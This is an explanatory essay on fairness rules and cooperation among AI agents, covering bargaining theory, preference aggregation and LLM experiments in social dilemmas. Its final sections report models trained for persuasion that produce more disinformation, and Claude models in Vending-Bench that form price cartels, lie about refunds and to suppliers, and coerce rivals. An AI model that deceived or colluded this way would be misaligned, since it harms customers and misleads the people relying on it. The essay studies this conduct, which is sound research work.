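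This is awkward for AI systems because a firm can choose how its agent describes its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash rule, a party always does best to claim as little fear of risk as it plausibly can. If both parties do this when dividing a single good, they split it equally, but a firm that describes its preferences honestly may get less.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) raises the more theoretical problem that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose one charging slot must go to firm A or firm B. Giving it to either firm makes the product of their gains zero, but a coin toss gives each firm half a slot on average, which makes the product positive. A rational individual who was indifferent between two prizes would have no reason to prefer tossing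 a coin for them. For a group, the toss is fairer, so the conflict does not seem to be a reason to reject the rules. However, the firms must commit to the result, because applying the rule again after the toss would lead to another toss.

Nash had a second argument for the rule. In an earlier RAND paper, also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), he proposed to derive a solution either from axioms or from a model of the negotiation itself. The economist Ariel Rubinstein later developed the best-known model of this kind. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay multiplies its value by *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. Let *σ* be the share a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *σ* one round later, which is worth *δσ* now. The proposer must offer exactly that, so *σ* = 1 − *δσ*, which gives *σ* = 1/(1 + *δ*).

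The first proposer keeps two thirds of the pie if a round of delay destroys half of it, but just over half if a round destroys 1 per cent, which is close to the equal split under the Nash rule. Software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds lose very little by waiting, so moving first should give them almost no advantage.

### Comparing one party's gain with another's

Suppose B again switches to units a tenth the size, which multiplies all its gains by ten.

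| Timetable | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7 | 10 | 17 | 70 | 7 |
| M | 5 | 25 | 30 | 125 | 5 |
| N | 3 | 30 | 33 | 90 | 3 |

Maximizing the sum now gives N instead of L, and maximin gives L instead of N. Maximizing the product still gives M, because the change multiplies every product by ten, which doesn't affect their order.

The sum and maximin both require treating one unit of A's gain as worth the same as one unit of B's. This is an *interpersonal comparison* of utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's scales don't support. The Nash rule avoids the comparison. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* presents it as the only welfare function that meets its Pareto and independence conditions when people's utilities aren't comparable.

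Avoiding the comparison is a drawback when people want to make it. If B ran ambulances and A delivered parcels, most people would want B's gains to count for more. Multiplying B's gains by a constant doesn't change which option the Nash rule picks, so any extra weight has to enter as an exponent, which someone still has to choose. If we square B's gain before multiplying it by A's, M still wins, by 31.25 to 27 for N. If we cube it, N wins by 81 to about 78.

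Units also matter because the parties can misreport them. *FairFRESH* (2026), which describes a meal recommender for households, shows that a member can benefit from exaggerating their gains under the sum and from understating them under maximin. In the timetable example, B can change the choice under the sum from L to N by reporting ten times its true gains, and A can change the choice under maximin from N to L by reporting a tenth of its own. Such rescaling doesn't affect the choice under an exact Nash rule, but other misreports still can, such as A or B pretending not to mind risk. *FairFRESH* also cites a general result that if people may rank three or more options in any order, any non-random rule that can select every option and never rewards lying must let one person dictate the result.

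A version of the same problem arises in training language models, because developers often ask many people which of two answers they prefer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that how often people choose an answer overall need not reflect how much utility it gives them on average. Suppose six users in ten prefer answer X by 2 units, the other four prefer answer Y by 10, and each user's chance of choosing an answer follows the standard logistic function of the strength of their preference. X then wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, although the average user would be 2.8 units better off with Y. That average is meaningful only if the users' units are comparable.

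### When two fair rules meet

Suppose A's agent follows the sum and insists on L, while B's agent follows maximin and insists on N. If neither gives way, both firms get their fallback, so A misses out on a gain of 3 under N and B misses out on a gain of 1 under L. Each would have done better to accept the other's proposal.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In their simplest game, two agents each choose Bach or Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they differ. Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects Bach, while maximising the lower payoff (maximin) selects Stravinsky. The Nash rule, which maximises the product of the payoffs, selects a shared coin toss between the two, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5,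 compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

The problem doesn't arise when the game is symmetric between the players. If the two matching outcomes were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss between them would satisfy every rule that ignores the players' identities. Such rules can also exclude some outcomes in unequal games. In Stastny and colleagues' example of a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select (1, 11). Several reasonable answers may still remain, as with L, M and N.

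One test of this problem used a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins require both agents to arrive together, and these produce the largest total gain but benefit one agent more. A single agent can collect the other coins alone. An agent trained to maximize the total aims for the shared coins every time, while an agent trained on an objective that penalizes inequality expects the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin alone. The agents trained separately and learned to punish partners who defected.

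A score of 0 meant that cooperation had broken down, and 1 meant the best possible result under at least one of the two rules. Pairs that followed the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95. A pair that followed different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped roles, so following different rules did not always hurt cooperation. When it did, this was partly because agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

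Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents, which accepted both rules and could switch after detecting that a partner was following the other one. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was, and making both flexible gave 0.91. However, a flexible agent follows the rule of an inflexible partner, so each firm would like the other's agent to be the flexible one. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly and chose from a short list of rules written by the researchers. Agents from separate companies might disagree about the payoffs as well as about fairness.

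### One assistant, several people

A single AI system that serves several people has to choose a rule for weighing their interests. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train a model on a welfare or bargaining objective covering several groups. Most assistants already in use have no such objective. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, with weights that someone else supplies. They tested 26 models on tasks with explicit policies, such as following a senior manager's instruction over a junior colleague's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2 per cent accuracy when users agreed and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted.

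Those tests specified whose wishes took priority. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, the independent researcher Yuxuan Du (2026) examined what models do when nobody has said how to combine the users' preferences. In each case, two users rated five options and wanted one joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 cases used synthetic ratings, and half used real film ratings. In 1,200 cases, the sum and maximin favoured different options.

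GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each responded to three versions of every case, giving 18,000 responses in total. In one version, the request left open who should decide how to combine the ratings. In another, the users kept that decision for themselves and asked the model to consult them if the choice mattered. In the third, the users left the decision to the model.

When the rules selected different options and nobody had said who should decide, the models recommended an option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users kept the decision, the models almost never recommended one. Instead, they explained which option each rule would select and asked which rule the users wanted. When the users delegated the decision, the models always recommended an option, but they differed in which one they chose. The table shows how often they picked the option with the larger sum. Nearly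 all their other choices matched maximin.

| Cases where the rules disagreed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ratings, nobody specified | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Synthetic ratings, delegated to model | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, nobody specified | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, delegated to model | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

All the models could apply either rule, and they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which one to use. Without that instruction, they did not seem to apply a consistent standard of fairness, since repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A developer who wants a particular rule should therefore state it in the instructions, and users who care about the result should ask which rule applies.

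The study covered only pairs of users and single exchanges, treated one person's rating of 4 as equal to another's, and had no fallback. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9, and option D at 4 and 4. Two of the models chose C when given the decision, and the third chose D. If the options were restaurants and the first user rated an evening at home at 3, the fallback test would have ruled out C, which that user rated 1, before either rule was applied.

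## Checking whether systems defect when each pursues its own score

After a designer has decided what counts as a gain, the next step is to check whether the agents will reach it without help. The usual starting point is *own-score training*, in which each agent learns to maximise only its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. We can work out the outcome of this training exactly for the depot game.

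### Why each learner drifts towards defection

Suppose A's agent spreads its demand with probability *p* and B's agent with probability *q*. Averaging over the four outcomes gives

A's expected payoff = 1 − *p* + 2*q*

and B's expected payoff is 1 − *q* + 2*p*. A's agent controls only *p*, and raising *p* by 0.1 costs its firm 0.1 whatever *q* is. A learner that adjusts *p* to improve its own score will therefore keep lowering it, and B's agent will do the same to *q*. But the two payoffs add up to 2 + *p* + *q*, which rises with both probabilities. Every step that improves one agent's score makes the total smaller.

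Suppose both agents start at 0.5, so each firm averages 1.5, and each round of training lowers both probabilities by 0.1. In the first round, A's agent raises A's payoff by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.2. B's agent does the same to A, so both firms end the round 0.1 worse off. After five rounds, both probabilities are zero and each firm gets 1. Neither agent has made a mistake that it could detect, because if A's agent had stayed at 0.5 while B's agent changed, A would get only 0.5.

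A learner that works by trial and error also ends up grabbing. Its payoff averages 1 + 2*q* on the nights it grabs and 2*q* on the nights it spreads, so grabbing looks better by exactly 1 at every stage of training. This happens even if the agents aren't trying to beat each other, although a score based on rank would give them a reason to.

The derivation assumes that B's agent doesn't react to what A's agent did on earlier nights. If it does, tonight's choice affects tomorrow's *q*, and A's agent may gain enough on later nights to offset what it loses by spreading tonight.

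### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* measures how much the parties can lose by acting separately. It is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the depot game this is 4/2 = 2, so agents that each pursue their own score may get only half the best possible total.

Although their best equilibria differ, the stag hunt and Chicken versions of the depot have the same price of anarchy, because each has an equilibrium in which the agents choose at random and each score 1 on average.

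| Version of the depot | Best total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, the designer only has to steer the agents towards a good equilibrium that already exists. The original game has no such equilibrium, so someone has to change the objectives, the rules or the training.

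The ratio also has the problems that come with adding up payoffs. If B reports in units a tenth the size, the price of anarchy rises to 30/11, or about 2.7. If the depot instead pays each firm a flat 10 a night, it falls to 24/22, or about 1.1, although neither agent's incentives have changed. The ratio is therefore best used to compare designs for one system, measured in the same units throughout.

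### Learning agents before language models

Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites published an early test in 1996, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run reward. All of them learned to play well against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Two learners had more trouble with each other, because each kept changing its behaviour while the other was adapting to it. Agents with longer memories and more time to explore did best.

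A real depot agent would make many small decisions about when to plug in each van, rather than choosing once a night between two plans, and cooperation would be a pattern across those decisions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built games with this property in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In one, agents gathered fruit and could temporarily knock each other out of the game. Each agent trained its own neural network on its own reward, and conflict emerged when fruit was scarce. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues described selfish and mutually harmful behaviour as the normal result of training deep learners on individual rewards.

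### Does reasoning make language models less cooperative?

The derivation doesn't apply directly to a language model, because its developer hasn't trained it on the depot's payoffs. Only an experiment can show how the model behaves at the depot.

Early models often cooperated more than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also cooperated more than people, while the later Llama 3 exploited any partner that didn't always cooperate.

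Models that reason at length before answering seemed to reverse this. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player *public goods game*. Each player can keep its money or put it into a project that doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the players, so a contributor gets back half of what it put in. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. They then compared four pairs of models, running each model 100 times on each game.

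| Trials with cooperation, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

A self-interested player should keep the money in a single-round game, so these results alone don't show bad judgement. The repeated games are more worrying. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

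The table doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than whether they reason. The Claude pair is a cleaner comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and the effect there was small. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected without extended reasoning. Prompting GPT-4o to reason also kept the model constant, but GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial they ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest.

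In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group. Including a separate allowance for sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

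OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of cases, and o1-preview did so in 51 per cent, though it had only one run. The four models without extended reasoning never did. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the human experiment on which the researchers based the game. The o1-mini agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, no better than if everyone had kept everything. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, never free-rode at its medium setting, and gave about half its tokens largely regardless of what the others did.

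Newer results make it hard to draw a general rule about how reasoning affects cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and found that reasoning models adjusted to their partner's strategy more than non-reasoning models did. In a control game where cooperation is always the better choice, only the reasoning models cooperated every time. But in work that Tewolde describes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, six models averaged only 0.072 on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (cooperation), and recent models defected whether reasoning was on or off.

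Cooperation seems to vary more with a model's developer than with its size, reasoning ability or generation, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The study had 25 models play 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also varied among models from the same developer, falling from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano) among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. A firm that upgrades its scheduling agent may therefore change how cooperatively the agent deals with everyone else at the depot.

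Some of these models cooperate even when most people stop. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth.

### Sharing a resource that can run out

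With a shared resource, unlike in the depot game, overuse today leaves less for everyone tomorrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the set of three shared-resource simulations that Hammond and colleagues cite. In its fishery, five copies of a model share a lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and after each month's catch the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. The agents can each take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake. If they each take 11, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month.

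The agents chose their catches privately and then talked. Across the three simulations, GPT-4o lasted the full year in just over half of its runs and Claude 3 Opus in slightly under half, while most of the 15 models never did. Piatti and colleagues attributed these failures mainly to the models not foreseeing the long-term effects of greed. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) also found that large models could sustain the fishery and small ones generally could not without extra prompting. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to fish sustainably.

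Later models do better when fish are plentiful. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a version in which each agent needs seven units a round to stay in the game. When agents had no power to make rules, groups drawn from eight models lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When the lake's capacity shrank over time, only 20 per cent of runs lasted. The survival of the resource is a poor measure of mutual gain. In the plentiful version, Mistral Large 3's lake lasted in every run, but on average fewer than two of the five agents were still in the game at the end.

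Agents can know how much of a shared resource is sustainable to take and still exhaust it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studied a shared pool in which one agent has more power than the rest. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B could work out the sustainable amount almost perfectly when asked, yet they exhausted the pool within a round or two. Other agents meant to cooperate but didn't adjust as the pool shrank. In one case, the pool was down to $30 and could sustain a total withdrawal of $15, but three agents took $9 each.

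In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games played on a map. In the first, five agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In the second, eaten apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. The agents couldn't talk, had to discover some of the rules, and played each map five times, keeping notes between attempts.

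In the river game, nearly every model left the cleaning to fewer agents as the attempts went on. An agent that saw others cleaning often concluded that it could concentrate on picking. In the orchard game, every team ate the last apple before time ran out. Claude Opus 5.5's agents worked out that waiting for regrowth was worthwhile and kept their orchard alive much longer than the other teams did, but from the third attempt they mostly decided that restraint only left more for their rivals.

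Guo and colleagues then put five different models together. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river, which sustained the apples for everyone but cut its own score far below what it earned among copies of itself. In the orchard, it gave up on conserving apples and wrote in one note, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Each result rests on only three sampled maps, but the orchard result suggests that better foresight won't remove the problem, because this agent understood how the orchard worked and defected in response to the others. The derivation for the depot would lead us to expect this.

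### How far a small game predicts behaviour

A payoff table shows what an agent has reason to do, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a particular language model will do. The same model can behave differently in two versions of the same game. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-off prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated ones, even though repetition should make cooperation easier.

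Adding a realistic story changes the results again. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 one-off scenarios with the structure of standard games, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival state will do. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent. The table compares two models that also appeared in Affonso's study.

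| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Repeated, abstract options | One-off, realistic story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |

The order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano reverses. Gemini 3 Pro's drop makes sense, since a one-off game is like a last round, when it always defected. GPT-5 Nano's rise can't come from removing future rounds, so the wording or the subject probably explains it. Some differences between models carry over, since Claude's larger models were among the most cooperative in all of these comparisons.

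*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives two further reasons for caution. Matrix games leave out how real dilemmas unfold over time, and models' training data includes a lot of writing about these games, so a model may be repeating a well-known strategy instead of working out what to do. All of the experiments above are also simulations, so they don't show how an agent behaves when a firm has told it to cut charging costs and judges it on the result.

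It therefore seems safest to use the payoff table to predict which way further optimisation will push an agent. Piche and colleagues (2025) found that initially cooperative language models became opportunistic when trained on their individual rewards. A model that passes a cooperation test may fail it after its owner tunes it to the owner's score.

### Four checks before deployment

The first check is to find the equilibria by testing every combination of actions. If ten firms each choose between two charging plans, there are 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. If the firms are interchangeable, only the number that cooperate matters, leaving 11 cases. When there are too many combinations to list, the designer can hold all the agents but one fixed, train that one on its own score, and see whether it finds a way to score higher. If it does, the current behaviour isn't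 an equilibrium.

Next, the designer should measure how strong the temptation to defect is. A *Schelling diagram* plots the average payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other parties that cooperate. In the depot game, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so a charge for grabbing has to exceed 1 to remove the temptation. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses these diagrams to verify that its simulated environments are social dilemmas.

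The third check is to simulate the system as it will run, with the same instructions, the same memory and the models that other firms are likely to use. These details can affect how often agents cooperate. In a public goods game reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when given no history but cooperated only about 70 per cent of the time when given the last 80 rounds, while Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate didn't change. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation collapsed faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. The simulation should also include a known final round, and the designer should compare each party's result with its fallback.

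The check also needs enough runs. If a system succeeds in five runs out of five, as GPT-5.4 Mini did in Rehm's fishery, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent takes 59 independent runs without a failure.

The last check is to freeze the finished system and train an adversary against it, rewarding the adversary only for its own score. Piatti and colleagues tried a milder version. They took four GPT-4o agents that had already spent three months together and added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average gain fell by almost half. Training may produce a more damaging opponent than instructions do. In *Social Priors* (2026), training had made one of five agents antisocial, and none of 15 fishery runs lasted 12 months.

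Suppose the depot closes after ten nights and B's agent plays tit-for-tat. An adversary that grabs every night gets 3 on the first night and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 12, less than the 20 it would get by always spreading. A well-trained adversary would spread for nine nights and grab on the tenth, for a total of 21. Firm B then gets 18, still well above its fallback of 10. If B's agent instead spread every night no matter what, the adversary would grab every night and collect 30, and B would get nothing.

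## Removing rivalry added by ranking and competitive training

The agents in the previous section cared only about their own scores. Designers often give agents a motive to beat each other as well, by rewarding whichever comes first. Leaderboards, tournaments and training methods that keep the best of several agents all do this, and they can create conflict that isn't in the underlying game.

### How ranking changes the depot game

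Suppose each firm judges its agent by how far it finishes ahead of the other firm. Subtracting B's expected payoff, 1 − *q* + 2*p*, from A's, 1 − *p* + 2*q*, gives

A's lead = 3*q* − 3*p*.

B's lead is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is now zero-sum.

| A's lead over B | B spreads | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A spreads** | 0 | −3 |
| **A grabs** | 3 | 0 |

Spreading now reduces the reward of A's agent by 3 instead of 1, because the 2 that B gains also counts against it. This triples the agent's incentive to defect. The lead is 0 whether both agents cooperate or both defect, so they gain nothing from mutual cooperation, even though it would give each firm 2 instead of 1.

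Repeating the game every night doesn't help, because retaliation no longer hurts an agent that keeps defecting. The first agent to defect gains a lead of 3 that night. If both then defect every night, each later night adds 0 to that lead, the same as if both had cooperated, so an agent that always defects can never fall behind.

Ranking can also reward an agent for harming its rival at a loss to itself. Suppose A's agent can file false fault reports about B's vans, which lowers A's score by 0.5 and B's by 2. An agent that maximises its own score has no reason to do this, but a ranked agent does, because it raises A's lead by 1.5. If both agents grab and both file reports, each firm gets 1 − 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. This is worse than their fallback of 1, and neither agent has gained a lead.

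The effect is weaker when there are more agents. Suppose *n* agents all play one another, and an agent's standing is its own score minus the average score of the others. Adding 2 to one opponent's score raises that average by only 2/(*n* − 1). The table shows how each choice in a single match affects an agent's standing.

| Entrants | Cost of spreading | Gain if both spread instead of both grabbing | Gain from false reports |
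|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.45 |

With 40 entrants, the incentives are close to those of agents that care only about their own scores, and two agents that cooperate pull ahead of almost everyone else. This helps explain how tit-for-tat won the prisoner's dilemma tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, even though it can never finish a match ahead of its partner. But if two agents compete for first place and can recognise each other, the top row applies to their match no matter how many others enter.

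### Ranking entrants who never meet

An organiser could avoid the problem by paying entrants in proportion to their scores. Caspar Oesterheld, writing in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026), considers this impractical. It would reward people just for entering, an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling regulations, and the organiser still couldn't control the prestige of coming first.

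Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group, and the organiser ranks it only against its own group. Suppose A's and C's agents are in one group and B's is in the other. A's agent gets a payoff of 1 − *p* + 2*q* from its match with B's and competes for rank with C's. B's payoff doesn't affect that ranking, so spreading lowers the payoff of A's agent by 1 again, and filing false reports lowers it by 0.5.

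The split removes only the rivalry that ranking added, and the depot is still a social dilemma. The split also requires each match to start afresh. If B's agent carried money or memories from one match to the next, A's agent could try to leave it in a state that would hurt C.

The main drawback of splitting the field is that it gives less information about each strategy. With 40 entrants, a strategy meets 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes the sampling error in its average score about 40 per cent larger. This matters less in a larger field, but a larger field also has less need for a split.

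Outsiders may also undo the split. Anyone can run all the published strategies against one another and announce an overall winner. Even if the organiser publishes only the scores, people can compare the two groups' winners, which gives entrants who care about that comparison a reason to be spiteful again. Oesterheld considers reporting each score relative to the best in its group, but two nearly identical strategies in different groups could reveal the original scores. Publishing only the ranks would prevent this, but it would hide whether the runner-up was close behind and give entrants more reason to try a risky strategy.

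How much spite matters depends on the game. Oesterheld guesses that it has had little effect on simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer no way to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself, and expects more opportunities for it in complex games. A developer choosing between candidate agents could avoid rewarding spite by having every candidate play the same fixed set of partners, and never one another, before comparing their scores.

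### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Rivalry can also come from a market, where a customer who picks one seller turns down another. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win such contests. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

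For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between the messages and gave reasons. In the simpler method, El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In the second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They prompted the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

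The table gives the results of the second method. The win rate is measured against the untrained model, so a change of +5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of the time.

| Setting and harm | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: win rate | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
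| Elections: populist rhetoric | +3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases. In one, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. The gains in persuasion carried over to people in the one comparison El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original model's in 520 of 925 pairs.

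The increases look larger in relative terms. The abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Winning and deceiving are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent with almost no gain in sales, while Llama became more engaging on social media and spread less disinformation. The experiment also doesn't isolate rivalry as the cause. A single seller trained to maximise purchases might also learn to exaggerate, and El and Zou didn't test this by training a model on ratings of one message at a time. The audience saw only the messages, so a false claim could count against the model only if it sounded implausible.

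Rivalry adds waste. If two shops both train their models this way and become equally persuasive, each still wins half the customers, but those customers know less about what they are buying.

### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Larger models have behaved worse in longer simulations. Andon Labs is a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, it gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine and scores it on its bank balance after a year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade and email one another. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, quotes a prompt that threatened all but the most profitable agents with shutdown. The agents in that version were therefore competing for rank as well as money.

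Three Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels at customers' expense, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that other distributors had quoted 50 to 80 cents a packet for crisps.

Anthropic traced some of this to training in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, which no longer lied about refunds or tried to control its rivals, but earned much less.

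| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Andon Labs suspects that forgetting also caused part of the drop at maximum effort, because the model reasoned at such length that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

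Anthropic published no figures for the effect of the training, and other differences between the new model and its predecessor could also explain the improvement. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, although Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that the bad behaviours had disappeared. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

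Some of the misconduct soon returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both. Fable 5 often noted that its customers were simulated, so it might treat real ones differently.

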